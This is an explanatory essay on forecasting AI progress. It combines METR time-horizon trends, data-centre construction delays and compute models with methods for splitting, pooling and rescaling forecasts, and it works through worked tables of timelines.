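Cotra has suggested that progress could be faster than expected if long tasks are mostly collections of shorter ones. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month of software work can usually be split up, and a project that takes years almost always is. If long tasks could be completely broken down this way, agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some managing and others doing the work. She doubts that this will fully work, because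 splitting a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months, but she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. Time horizons beyond a few weeks would then matter much less, and the target horizons of one or three years that some forecasters use would be too demanding.

### Which past cases count as similar?

Both sides in these arguments claim to be learning from the past. Kokotajlo had already complained about the confusion this causes in a 2021 post, *Taboo "Outside View"*. He wrote that "outside view" originally meant comparing a case with a class of similar ones, but that people had begun to use it for extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting conclusions that sound strange. He argued that evidence that the original method works well gave the others undeserved credibility, and he recommended naming the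 specific method instead.

In the dialogue, for example, Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments that imply wild conclusions, such as a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use within 10 or 20 years. Kokotajlo thought this scepticism was a poor guide to the truth compared with building and debating models. Erdil's scepticism might still be a sensible habit, but no set of completed projects supports it in the way that past road projects support Hong Kong's allowance for delay.

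Naming the method doesn't settle which past cases to use. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it. This problem is usually attributed to the view that probabilities are frequencies, but in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that every informative account of probability has a version of it. He thinks that part of the problem goes away if all probabilities are conditional. The chance of a delay given that a forecast is a company's plan and the chance given that it extends a computing trend would then both be valid. Hájek concedes that he hasn't solved the remaining practical problem of which one to act on.

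Earlier trend forecasts of AI also give mixed evidence about whether to expect delays. The roboticist Hans Moravec extended the growth in computing power and predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain around 2010, according to Erdil, who knew of the prediction second-hand. If this happens in 2027, it will have taken 39 years instead of 22, a ratio of actual to predicted time of about 1.8. Cotra's 2020 model also depended on trends in computing, and its median forecast was about 2050. If the AI it describes arrives in 2030, it will have taken ten years instead of 30, a ratio of about 0.3.

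Both forecasts belong to the reference class that seems most relevant, but one would justify nearly doubling the wait and the other cutting it by two-thirds. With so few cases, the class supports a wide range but no particular shift. It also mixes errors in the trend itself with errors about things the trend doesn't cover. Moravec's computing trend held up reasonably well, but he underestimated how much AI would need besides computing power.

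For forecasting the trend alone, the many technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied are a better reference class than project overruns, although AI capability differs from product cost. In their tests, progress fell slightly behind the forecasts only at horizons beyond about 11 years, and most of the AI milestones now in dispute are one to four years away. For forecasts that short, their data support considerably widening the uncertainty range but not moving the median later.

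## What if the data centres behind the trend are built late?

AI companies have improved their models partly by using much more computing power every year. That computing power comes from data centres, which take time to finance, build, connect to a power supply and fill with chips. Large construction projects usually finish late, so data on overruns can justify adjusting a trend forecast if delays slow the growth in computing power that has helped sustain the trend. The size of the adjustment depends on how closely AI progress follows computing power, and on whether new data centres take longer to complete than the ones behind the trend.

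### A model linking time horizons to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what slower growth in compute would do to METR's time horizons. They assume that an AI's horizon depends on its effective compute (training compute times the efficiency of the algorithms). They also assume that the compute available for experiments is the only thing that limits how fast algorithms improve. Algorithmic progress adjusts to a change in compute within months, and after that:

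horizon growth = k × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Growth here means the yearly change in the logarithm of a quantity. k measures how strongly the horizon responds to more training compute, and r measures how strongly algorithmic progress responds to more experiments. The estimate for k is about 0.45, so doubling the training compute lengthens the horizon by about 37% if the algorithms stay the same. The value used for r is 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI.

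If a company keeps splitting its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both kinds grow at the same rate and the formula becomes simpler:

future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

When compute grows half as fast, the horizon takes twice as long to double, but only if k is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is, because OpenAI's compute and its models' horizons both grew at steady rates up to 2025. They also checked two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in training compute. A single value of k explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how well each model's size suited its training data. The curve flattened a little for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

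Compute and time horizons have both grown steadily, but this doesn't show that compute growth caused horizon growth, since staff numbers were rising in the same years. When the model includes staff numbers, halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%, compared with 50% when it leaves them out.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its compute grows at roughly the past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. In their forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the plain trend implies. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed most because the trend reaches the earlier ones before the slowdown begins. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, the delay for week-long tasks at 50% success grows from two years to seven.

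These dates were based on horizons doubling every seven months. If they doubled every four months, as they have recently, AI would reach month-long tasks by the summer of 2027. A slowdown starting in 2028 would be too late to delay that, but it could still delay horizons of a work year or more.

### How late builds change the doubling time

Suppose a company multiplies its compute by the same factor in every round of building, and starts each round when the last one opens. A round used to take 12 months, as planned, but now takes 18. Compute growth falls by a third, and in this model a four-month doubling time becomes six months. In general:

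new doubling time = old doubling time × (actual length of future builds / actual length of past builds)

The formula does not use the planned length. If past rounds were also planned to take 12 months but took 18, the measured trend already includes the delay and needs no correction.

The table applies the formula to a wait for a horizon of one work year, starting from 16 hours.

| Past builds took | Future builds take | Doubling time | Wait |
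|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| 12 months | 18 months | 6 months | 42 months |
| 18 months | 18 months | 4 months | 28 months |
| 25 months | 30 months | 4.8 months | 33 months |
| 13 months | 18 months | 5.5 months | 39 months |

The last two rows use figures from Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which analysed Epoch AI's records of 20 American AI data centres. Sites powered mainly by the grid took an average of 25 months from announcement or first construction to first operation, compared with 13 months for sites that generated their own power. For future sites, *The Compute Coalition* assumes 30 and 18 months respectively, partly because the queue for grid connections has grown. These corrections are rough because the paper, by its own account, leans towards caution, and its averages include some sites that hadn't opened yet.

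The formula also assumes that each round waits for the last one, whereas companies often have several sites under way at once. If they kept starting sites at the old rate and each one took six months longer, compute would reach every level six months late and then grow as fast as before. The 28-month wait would become 34 months instead of 42. Epoch AI gives a reason to expect a wait between the two. Investors are reluctant to commit hundreds of billions of dollars until they have seen the returns on the last round, so a late site can delay the decision to build the next one.

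### Are data centres taking longer than they used to?

Most published figures compare what developers announced with what they delivered. Sightline Climate (2026), a data firm, counted at least 16 gigawatts of large data centres, measured by the electricity they can draw, due to open worldwide in 2026. Only about five gigawatts were under construction, and the firm expected 30–50% of the 16 to open later than 2026. In 2025, 26% of expected capacity was late. Olivia Wang, a Sightline analyst, told Latitude Media (2026) that developers had probably planned the 2025 sites before the current shortages of labour and equipment, so she expected the 2026 sites to struggle more. If she is right, delays are getting worse, and a trend forecast does need a correction.

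Patrizio (2026), in *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*, reported the same range in July and attributed it to a firm called Currence. But Currence's figures match Sightline's, including the count of 777 projects tracked, so they are not independent evidence.

The research firm SemiAnalysis disputes the estimate. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, used satellite images and local filings, and concluded that the two largest cloud companies alone had more than five gigawatts under construction. Over six months, their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed by about 1% for sites that the big cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites they lease. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts. The forecasts also already allow for developers missing their dates, so their stability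 suggests that the allowance was about right, but it doesn't show that developers finish on time.

Announced capacity is a poor baseline. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests to connect more than 410 gigawatts of large users, mostly data centres. The grid's record demand is about 85 gigawatts. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) explains that developers often file several requests for one project because joining the queue costs little. In its four regional comparisons, delivered capacity was 38% to 70% of what had been expected. Those percentages can't be converted into an overrun ratio, because they mix late projects with some that nobody was going to build.

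Individual sites give clearer comparisons of planned and actual build times. In March 2025 the developer of a New Jersey data centre for the cloud company Nebius planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11 months, an overrun ratio of about 2.6. Equipment arrived late, and installing the cooling and electrical systems took much longer than putting up the building. Even 11 months is very fast for the industry, so a project can badly miss its plan and still add compute faster than the projects behind the trend.

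Oracle's New Mexico campus, meant for OpenAI, is a worse case. It was publicly scheduled to operate by the end of 2026, but in June Oracle told investors to expect delivery in the first half of 2027. By June, permit problems had led Oracle to replace the planned gas turbines with fuel cells, the state had refused to let the gas pipeline cross its land, and federal regulators had opened a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026) reports that in September Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* gives the planned launch as 2028 and reports that Oracle isn't abandoning the site. Oracle has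 also moved several other OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*. Any of these that open late in 2028 will miss OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher.

At the other extreme, Elon Musk's xAI built its first Colossus data centre, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days, compared with the one to two years that Epoch AI considers usual. The Carnegie Endowment considers Colossus unrepresentative because xAI brought in mobile gas generators and ran turbines before it had formal air permits. But the project shows that a company in enough of a hurry can shorten the wait for power, which is often the longest part of construction.

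Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports that the satellite-imagery firm SynMax found about 40% of American sites due in 2026 at risk of finishing more than three months late, which the companies denied. But SynMax also says on its blog that the median time to come online fell by five months in 2025. Both can be true if developers' plans became more ambitious faster than construction sped up. A trend forecast depends only on construction speed, so the blog's figure is more relevant, though it comes from a company promoting its own data.

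Growth in the total supply of compute hasn't visibly slowed either. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Projected growth is slightly slower. In Epoch AI's list of the largest sites, the record for a single site rises almost fivefold between May 2026 and January 2028, doubling about every eight months. If the sites due at the end of that period all opened six months late, the record would double only every 11 months. Companies can spread their work over several sites, so growth in total compute would probably slow by less.

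### Power, chip factories and money

Construction can slow compute growth even if every project finishes on schedule, because larger projects take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long a company must wait at each scale of investment.

| What the company needs | Compute investment | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
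| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Every tenfold increase in compute adds roughly a year to the wait for it. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the longer waits delayed that to about 2035. These are expected times, and chip factories may take longer, as other megaprojects do. Epoch AI acknowledges that each tenfold increase could also add much less than a year.

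Power connections are already a bottleneck. Ansar and colleagues report that transformers that once took weeks to get now take two to three years, and that some finished data halls have stood idle for months for lack of grid equipment. New transformer factories may ease the shortage in 2027 or 2028, but training more electricians will probably take longer.

Borrowing to build AI data centres became harder in the autumn of 2026. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) reports that AI companies and their suppliers issued $113 billion of debt in June but only $23 billion in September. By November some banks were reluctant to fund new data centres even with guarantees from companies such as Google and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). Goldman Sachs still expects the largest cloud companies to borrow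 $420 billion in 2027, over 60% more than in 2026.

So far the strain is worst among the smaller firms that rent out AI chips. One of them, Nscale, had about 25,000 advanced chips running in August out of nearly 500,000 planned, and Parekh notes that Anthropic can leave a $45 billion contract with it if a West Virginia site is late. Anthropic seemed in better shape. In August Epoch AI used it as a case study and judged that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to the leading companies' compute growth, but most of the autumn's trouble came later. A funding shortage now would mainly affect sites that open in 2028 or later, since builders have already paid for much of what opens sooner.

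### Why AI progress might not slow with compute

A company whose new data centre is late can give training a larger share of its existing chips. Epoch AI thinks this could let the leading companies keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one to two years. Whitfill and colleagues assume in one calculation that training uses a tenth of OpenAI's research compute. If so, moving all of that compute to training would sustain the same growth rate for about 17 months without new chips. But this would stop experiments, and Whitfill and colleagues' model attributes about half of the growth in time horizons to experiments. Companies can also rent compute from competitors. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as a user of Colossus 2, xAI's second large data centre.

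Better algorithms might also make up for missing compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year, though their confidence interval runs from about two to 37. Their model assumes that this progress slows along with compute. If it instead continued at the same rate, and training compute had been growing fivefold a year, cutting compute growth by a third would reduce horizon growth by only about 19%. A four-month doubling time would then become about five months instead of six.

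The most important objection for the shortest forecasts is that AI may take over much of the research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that automated researchers could improve algorithms at an accelerating pace without more hardware. It considers the need for compute-heavy experiments one of the strongest counterarguments, but finds it unconvincing. Whitfill and colleagues assume this acceleration won't happen, and say their forecasts would no longer apply once it began.

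Recent growth already looks too fast for their model. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold a year. OpenAI's compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate up to 2025, so the model would now require compute to grow about eightfold a year too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Compute per dollar also rises, but it would have to at least double every year to close the gap. Unless research took a rapidly growing share of the spending, something besides compute has probably sped up the trend, perhaps training methods that suit METR's checkable tasks especially well, or AI's help with research.

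AI-run research could also make late data centres a bigger setback. If AI lets Anthropic's researchers design and code experiments several times as fast, they will have more experiments waiting for the same chips. If Tadepalli is right about how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from extra compute for experiments, a delay in the next data centres would slow the company down even while its AI tools kept improving.

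## How can both kinds of evidence go into one forecast?

A forecaster who knows how late projects run and how fast AI has improved has to combine both into one date or probability. They can split the forecast into parts and correct each one, pool several people's forecasts, start from a reference class and update on the trend, or rescale an old forecast based on how accurate it has been so far. Each approach suits a different kind of question, and AI could make all of them less reliable if it changes how fast projects finish.

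### Splitting the forecast

Suppose a company wants AI agents that can do its month-long software tasks about half the time. METR's trend in time horizons can be used to estimate the first part of the wait. At seven months per doubling, the horizon takes 24 months to grow from 16 hours to a month of work. The company's engineers then plan to spend another 12 months connecting the agents to its systems and learning how to check their work.

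The forecaster labels each part of the forecast as a trend or a plan, corrects it using the errors measured on that kind of forecast, and adds the results. An overrun ratio of 1.5 is slightly worse than the median for nuclear projects.

| Correction | Trend part | Deployment part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Ratio of 1.5 on the plan | 24 months | 18 months | 42 months |
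| Ratio of 1.5 on everything | 36 months | 18 months | 54 months |
| Ratio of 1.5 on the plan, horizon doubling every four months | 14 months | 18 months | 32 months |

The 54-month forecast counts past delays twice, because they already slowed the trend. Of the other corrections, the doubling time matters most. Using the recent four-month rate takes ten months off the forecast, while allowing for an overrun adds six. Kokotajlo's April revision of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to four, would alone shorten the trend part of the forecast by about five months. Using an overrun ratio of 1.4 instead of 1.5 changes the forecast by only about five weeks.

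The overrun correction matters more when deployment is the longer part. If the company planned three years of deployment, the same ratio would add 18 months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, separates capability, deployment and changes to society for this reason. Researchers' views of the later stages are also much less stable. The report notes that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation of jobs moved 48 years earlier.

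Splitting the forecast into parts has two weaknesses. The parts may overlap, since the company could do some of the deployment work while it waits for better models. If it can do half of that work early, the 42-month forecast falls to 33 months. The parts may also share a cause of delay, such as a shortage of computing power, which makes very early and very late totals more likely than if the parts were independent.

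The third weakness is that a part can be missing. The company's own tasks are messier than METR's tests, so an AI may have a shorter horizon on the company's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are shorter than on METR's tests by a factor of two or three, and that the gap isn't growing quickly. At four months per doubling, that adds four to six months. Naam's 33-fold gap would add about 20. His figure is for 80% success, which is a stricter standard, but the two estimates differ by more than most of the corrections in the table.

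### Pooling separate forecasts

Some questions don't split into parts. Suppose two people estimate the chance that OpenAI will have its automated researcher by March 2028. One extends AI trends and answers 70%. The other thinks of Hong Kong's road projects, nine in ten of which finished later than officials expected when the projects were ready for tender, and answers 10%.

The simplest way to pool these is to average them, which gives 40%. The main alternative is to average their log odds:

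log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

The log odds are 0.85 for 70% and −2.20 for 10%. Their average is −0.67, which converts back to about 34%.

The two rules differ most when somebody gives an extreme forecast. If the second person had said 0.1% instead of 10%, the simple average would fall only to 35%, but the log-odds average would fall to 5%. For less extreme forecasts, the choice hardly matters. In August, Kokotajlo's chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was just under 90%, Halstead's was 60% and Lifland's was 50%. Both rules give an average between 66% and 70%.

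*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the simple average. In its example, two experts put the chance of an event at 10% and 1%, and a listener has no idea which to trust. The simple average is 5.5%, and the log-odds average is about 3.2%. If one expert is exactly right and the listener can't tell which, 5.5% is correct because it weights each expert's answer by the chance that expert is right. Usually, though, each expert knows something the other doesn't, and this justification doesn't apply.

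In principle, a forecaster should treat other people's probabilities as evidence and update on them by the rules of probability. Baccelli and Stewart (2023), in *Support for Geometric Pooling*, found that geometric pooling can match this calculation when everyone starts from the same prior, the probability they held before seeing any evidence. Simple averaging can't match it except in trivial cases. For a yes-or-no question, geometric pooling is the same as averaging log odds.

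How far the pooled answer should move depends on whether the forecasters saw the same evidence. If they share a prior and each has separate evidence, the forecaster should add their log odds:

pooled log odds = sum of everyone's log odds − (number of people − 1) × prior log odds

Suppose six people start at 50% and each reaches 70%. If their evidence is independent, the formula gives over 99%. If they all read the same report, the answer is still 70%. If half of each person's evidence is common to all six, it is about 95%. Some forecasting researchers therefore move pooled probabilities away from the prior to allow for evidence that forecasters don't share. How far to move them depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and the direction depends on the prior. With independent evidence, 70% and 10% combine to 21% if both people started at 50%, but to 51% if they started at 20%.

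AI forecasters share much of their evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how many prominent people, including the AI Futures Project and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, revised their dates after METR's report on Anthropic. He complains that much of the evidence had been public for months, and that people were correcting their earlier failure to take it seriously. Pooling these revised forecasts as if they were independent would count the report several times.

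The same problem arises within one group. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because his three methods gave similar dates, but all three used the same model, with the same assumptions about growth in computing power. Lifland and colleagues also say they may have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed, although they tried not to look at the results before choosing. Lifland did look at the simplified model's results before choosing his inputs for AI speed-up.

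A practical remedy is to group forecasts by the evidence behind them and pool the groups. If five trend forecasters who all rely on METR's data say 70% and one forecaster who studies late projects says 10%, a plain average of all six gives 60%. Averaging the five first, then averaging the result with the 10%, gives 40%. The second method is better if the five really share a single source, but it gives the lone dissenter as much weight as the other five combined.

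### Starting from a reference class

The pooling formula needs a prior, and Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, worked one out for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has heard only how much research people are doing and that nobody has built AGI.

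Davidson treats each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Every failure lowers the estimate of that chance. With his preferred setting for how fast it falls:

chance of success in the next m years = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Here n is the number of years that have passed without success, and 1/N is the chance of success he would have given the first year. If N is 300, he would have given even odds of success within 299 years. At the end of 2020 n was 64, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

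The formula gives no help with choosing N. Davidson took it from reference classes, and considered each of his arguments fairly weak.

| Source of the first-year chance | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule, which uses no reference class | 1/2 | 20% |
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
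| Technologies that transformed work and society, upper bound | 1/130 | 7.7% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6.4% |
| Ambitious technologies, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| Ambitious technologies, lower bound | 1/3000 | 0.5% |

Laplace's rule is Pierre-Simon Laplace's method for estimating a chance one knows nothing about. Davidson rejects it here because it implies that in 1956 people should have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years. The estimates in the other rows depend heavily on judgment. The class he considers most relevant, ambitious technologies, gives anything from 0.5% to 12%. He found 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years, but this list leaves out the fields that failed. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to the method, likewise finds that the choice of classes makes a very big difference.

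The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. When Davidson counted growth in the total number of researcher-years instead of calendar years, his central estimate for 2036 rose from 4% to 8%. When he counted growth in the computing power used to develop AI, it was 15%. He averaged over all three, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and got 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. If AGI had not arrived by 2025, this average would fall to 4.6%.

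Davidson deliberately left all evidence about how good AI is out of this prior. He meant it as a starting point for people who would then add such evidence. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 has seen enough of AI trends to rule out AGI taking more than ten years, but has no evidence about when in those ten years it will come.

| First-year chance | AGI by end of 2027, prior alone | AGI by end of 2027, given that it comes within ten years |
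|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 10% |

The choice of reference class changes the prior by a factor of three but hardly matters after the update. The formula spreads probability almost evenly over a short period, so one year in ten gets about a tenth of it whatever N is. Any probability above that has to come from the trend. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their definition is close to Davidson's definition of AGI. Raising 10% to that range would require the remaining evidence to be about five to 16 times as likely if AGI were under a year away as if it were one to ten years away. High test scores alone aren't strong enough evidence, since a forecaster who expected AGI in 2031 would probably expect high scores now too. Evidence that AI is already speeding up research might be strong enough.

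A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning. The criticism is fair if one takes the first year literally, but Davidson sets N so that the chance of success over a longer period, such as a century, looks reasonable, and people can at least argue sensibly about that. Davidson himself raises a larger weakness. If forecasters can measure how far a technology has come and how fast it is moving, as they can with transistors on a chip, he thinks they should usually extend that rate instead. Few people agreed on such a measure for AI in 2021, which was a good reason to use his method then, but that reason is weaker now.

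### Using the forecaster's own record

Lifland and Kokotajlo describe how a forecaster can learn from a detailed published prediction. The forecaster writes a concrete scenario, waits, checks whether events are roughly following it and at what speed, then stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match.

time remaining = months left in the scenario / pace multiplier

With 20 months left, a pace multiplier of 0.65 gives about 31 months and a multiplier of 0.9 gives about 22.

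A forecast must count the remaining months from the point in the scenario that events have reached, not from today's date. In the AI Futures Project's calculation for *AI 2027*, 21 months separate the scenario's start in April 2025 from full automation of coding. By December 2026, 20 months have passed, but if events move at 0.75 times the scenario's pace, they have covered only 15 months of it. The remaining six will take eight at that pace, which puts full automation of coding in August 2027. Counting from the calendar date would leave only one month of the scenario and put the milestone within six weeks.

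The multiplier depends on how the forecaster averages. Seven of the 15 predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded for 2025 were about computing power, so averaging over individual predictions gives that topic nearly half the weight. Depending on the method, the same 15 outcomes give a multiplier between 0.58 and 0.84. If a forecast has 20 months left, dividing by the lowest multiplier gives 34 months and dividing by the highest gives 24.

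One multiplier can also hide errors in opposite directions. A forecaster on the blog Planned Obsolescence registered predictions for 2025 and later found that they had been somewhat too high for benchmark scores and much too low for AI revenue. Averaging the two errors would make the record look fairly good and correct neither. A forecaster with this record should correct benchmark and revenue forecasts separately.

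A short record justifies only a partial correction, as it did for Buehler's tutorial students. A cautious forecaster might go halfway between the measured 0.65 and no correction, which is a ratio of 1. Halfway on a ratio scale is the square root of 0.65, or about 0.81, which lengthens 20 months to 25. The 0.81 falls within the 0.7 to 0.9 that the AI Futures Project reported six months later, but one such case is little support for the halfway rule.

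Lifland's experience shows how quickly a lesson about forecasting can go out of date. The model behind *AI 2027* forecast a superhuman coder in December 2028, and he moved his own median to 2030 to allow for problems he couldn't name. In August 2026 he thought the later date looked more accurate, so he moved the new model's forecast later too, though by less. Three months later he expected an even more capable system, the Superhuman AI Researcher, in 2027.

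### What if AI changes how fast projects finish?

Nearly all the records of overruns describe work done by people. If AI now does much of the work, those records may no longer apply. METR's findings at Anthropic are the strongest evidence that this has begun in AI research. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards. METR thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the start of the acceleration.

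AI won't affect every project equally. Redwood Research estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times as long on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tests, and considers a factor well over 100 plausible. The author had expected a factor of about four. Records of past software projects may therefore become unreliable soonest for work like translating a program into another language, where the new version can be checked against the old one. They should stay reliable longer for projects where people must agree on what they want or test a system on real customers.

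For a split forecast, the objection is weaker than it sounds, because an overrun ratio compares a project with its plan, not with older projects. Suppose AI makes half of the company's deployment work three times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole project then goes 1.5 times as fast. That cancels an overrun ratio of 1.5, so deployment takes the planned 12 months. But this holds only if the engineers' plan left out AI. If the 12 months already assume AI's help, the project can still run 50% late, or later if the engineers overestimated that help, as the developers in METR's 2025 study did. Work on the Nebius data centre was fast but still badly missed its plan.

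AI's help can also shorten the trend part of the forecast, but a forecaster can count the same speed-up twice. If research goes 1.7 times as fast as it used to, progress that used to take 24 months takes 14. The four-month doubling time also gives 14 months, but it comes from recent data that already include some of AI's help. Dividing that 14 by 1.7 to get eight would make the forecast too short, just as adding past delays to a trend that already includes them would make it too long.

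The speed-up may keep growing, and the forecast then depends on how fast. The table starts from research going 1.7 times as fast and varies what happens to the extra 0.7.

| What happens to the extra speed | 24 months of progress at the old pace | 60 months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 14 months | 35 months |
| Doubles every year | 12 months | 24 months |
| Doubles every six months | 10 months | 18 months |

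The growth rate matters less than most other uncertainties for the nearer target, but it halves the wait for the more distant one. Mowshowitz says that small changes in acceleration can greatly change dates. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had slowed development and nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

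With pooled forecasts, a forecaster can turn the objection into a weight. If there is a chance w that project records no longer apply, and the trend forecaster's 70% would then be right, the combined forecast is:

w × 70% + (1 − w) × 10%

A w of 25% gives a forecast of 25%, and a w of 75% gives 55%. A weighted average is right here because the forecaster doesn't know which of two accounts of the world is true.

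Davidson's prior is the least suited to forecasting research that speeds up because of its own results, since its formula has no way to represent that feedback. The prior assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, and its main reference class consists of fields in which people did all the research. Doubling the number of trials in a year, to represent research going twice as fast, raises the chance of AGI in 2027 only from 0.3% to 0.5%.

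The pace multiplier works better here because it measures what happened, and *AI 2027* already includes AI speeding up research. But different measures now give different speeds. METR's estimate puts AI speed-up five months ahead of the scenario, so by that measure events covered 24 months of the scenario in 19, a multiplier of about 1.26. At that pace, 20 remaining months would take 16, compared with 22 to 29 at the overall multiplier of 0.7 to 0.9. AI speed-up drives most of what follows in the scenario, so it should probably get more weight than a company's valuation, although METR's figure is only one estimate for one company.

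### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the forecaster wants to know and what evidence exists.

| Question | Method | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| When will a company have a working system in use? | Split the forecast into trend and plan | Missing a part, or correcting the trend for delays it already contains |
| Will something happen by a given date, when several people disagree? | Pool their probabilities | Counting shared evidence several times |
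| How likely is a technology whose progress nobody can measure? | Start from a reference class and update | The class decides the answer |
| When will the rest of an earlier detailed forecast come true? | Apply a pace multiplier | Assuming that the past pace will continue |

For test scores alone, extrapolating the trend is enough, with a wide range around the forecast. When a question about AI involves both a measured trend and a deployment stage, it is usually best to start by splitting it into those parts, to make clear which evidence applies to each. The other methods can then supply the probabilities for each part.

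The company that wants agents for month-long tasks can use this approach. Its forecasters start in May 2026, when the best horizon was about 16 hours. They pool their opinions about the trend and give a 70% chance to the four-month doubling time, because the most recent models have kept to it, and 30% to the seven-month one. For deployment they use a spread close to that of the nuclear schedules: a 25% chance of the planned 12 months, a 50% chance of 18 and a 25% chance of 24. They assume the trend and the deployment time are independent.

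| Trend part | Deployment part | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 12 months | 26 months | 17.5% |
| 14 months | 18 months | 32 months | 35% |
| 24 months | 12 months | 36 months | 7.5% |
| 14 months | 24 months | 38 months | 17.5% |
| 24 months | 18 months | 42 months | 15% |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 7.5% |

Adding the probabilities from the top, the total passes 50% at 32 months, so the median is January 2029. The average is 35 months.

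The forecasters can now see how much their judgments affect the median, which is 32 months. It rises to 42 if they swap the weights on the two doubling times, and falls to 26 if they assume that deployment always takes the planned 12 months. If the AI's horizon on the company's own tasks is half as long as on METR's tests, the trend part of the forecast needs one more doubling and the median rises to 36.

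Lastly, they might give even odds that AI will make deployment 1.5 times as fast as these figures imply. The median stays at 32 months, but the chance of finishing within 30 months rises from 17.5% to 44%. A company deciding whether to sign a three-year contract with its current software supplier would find that probability more useful than the median.
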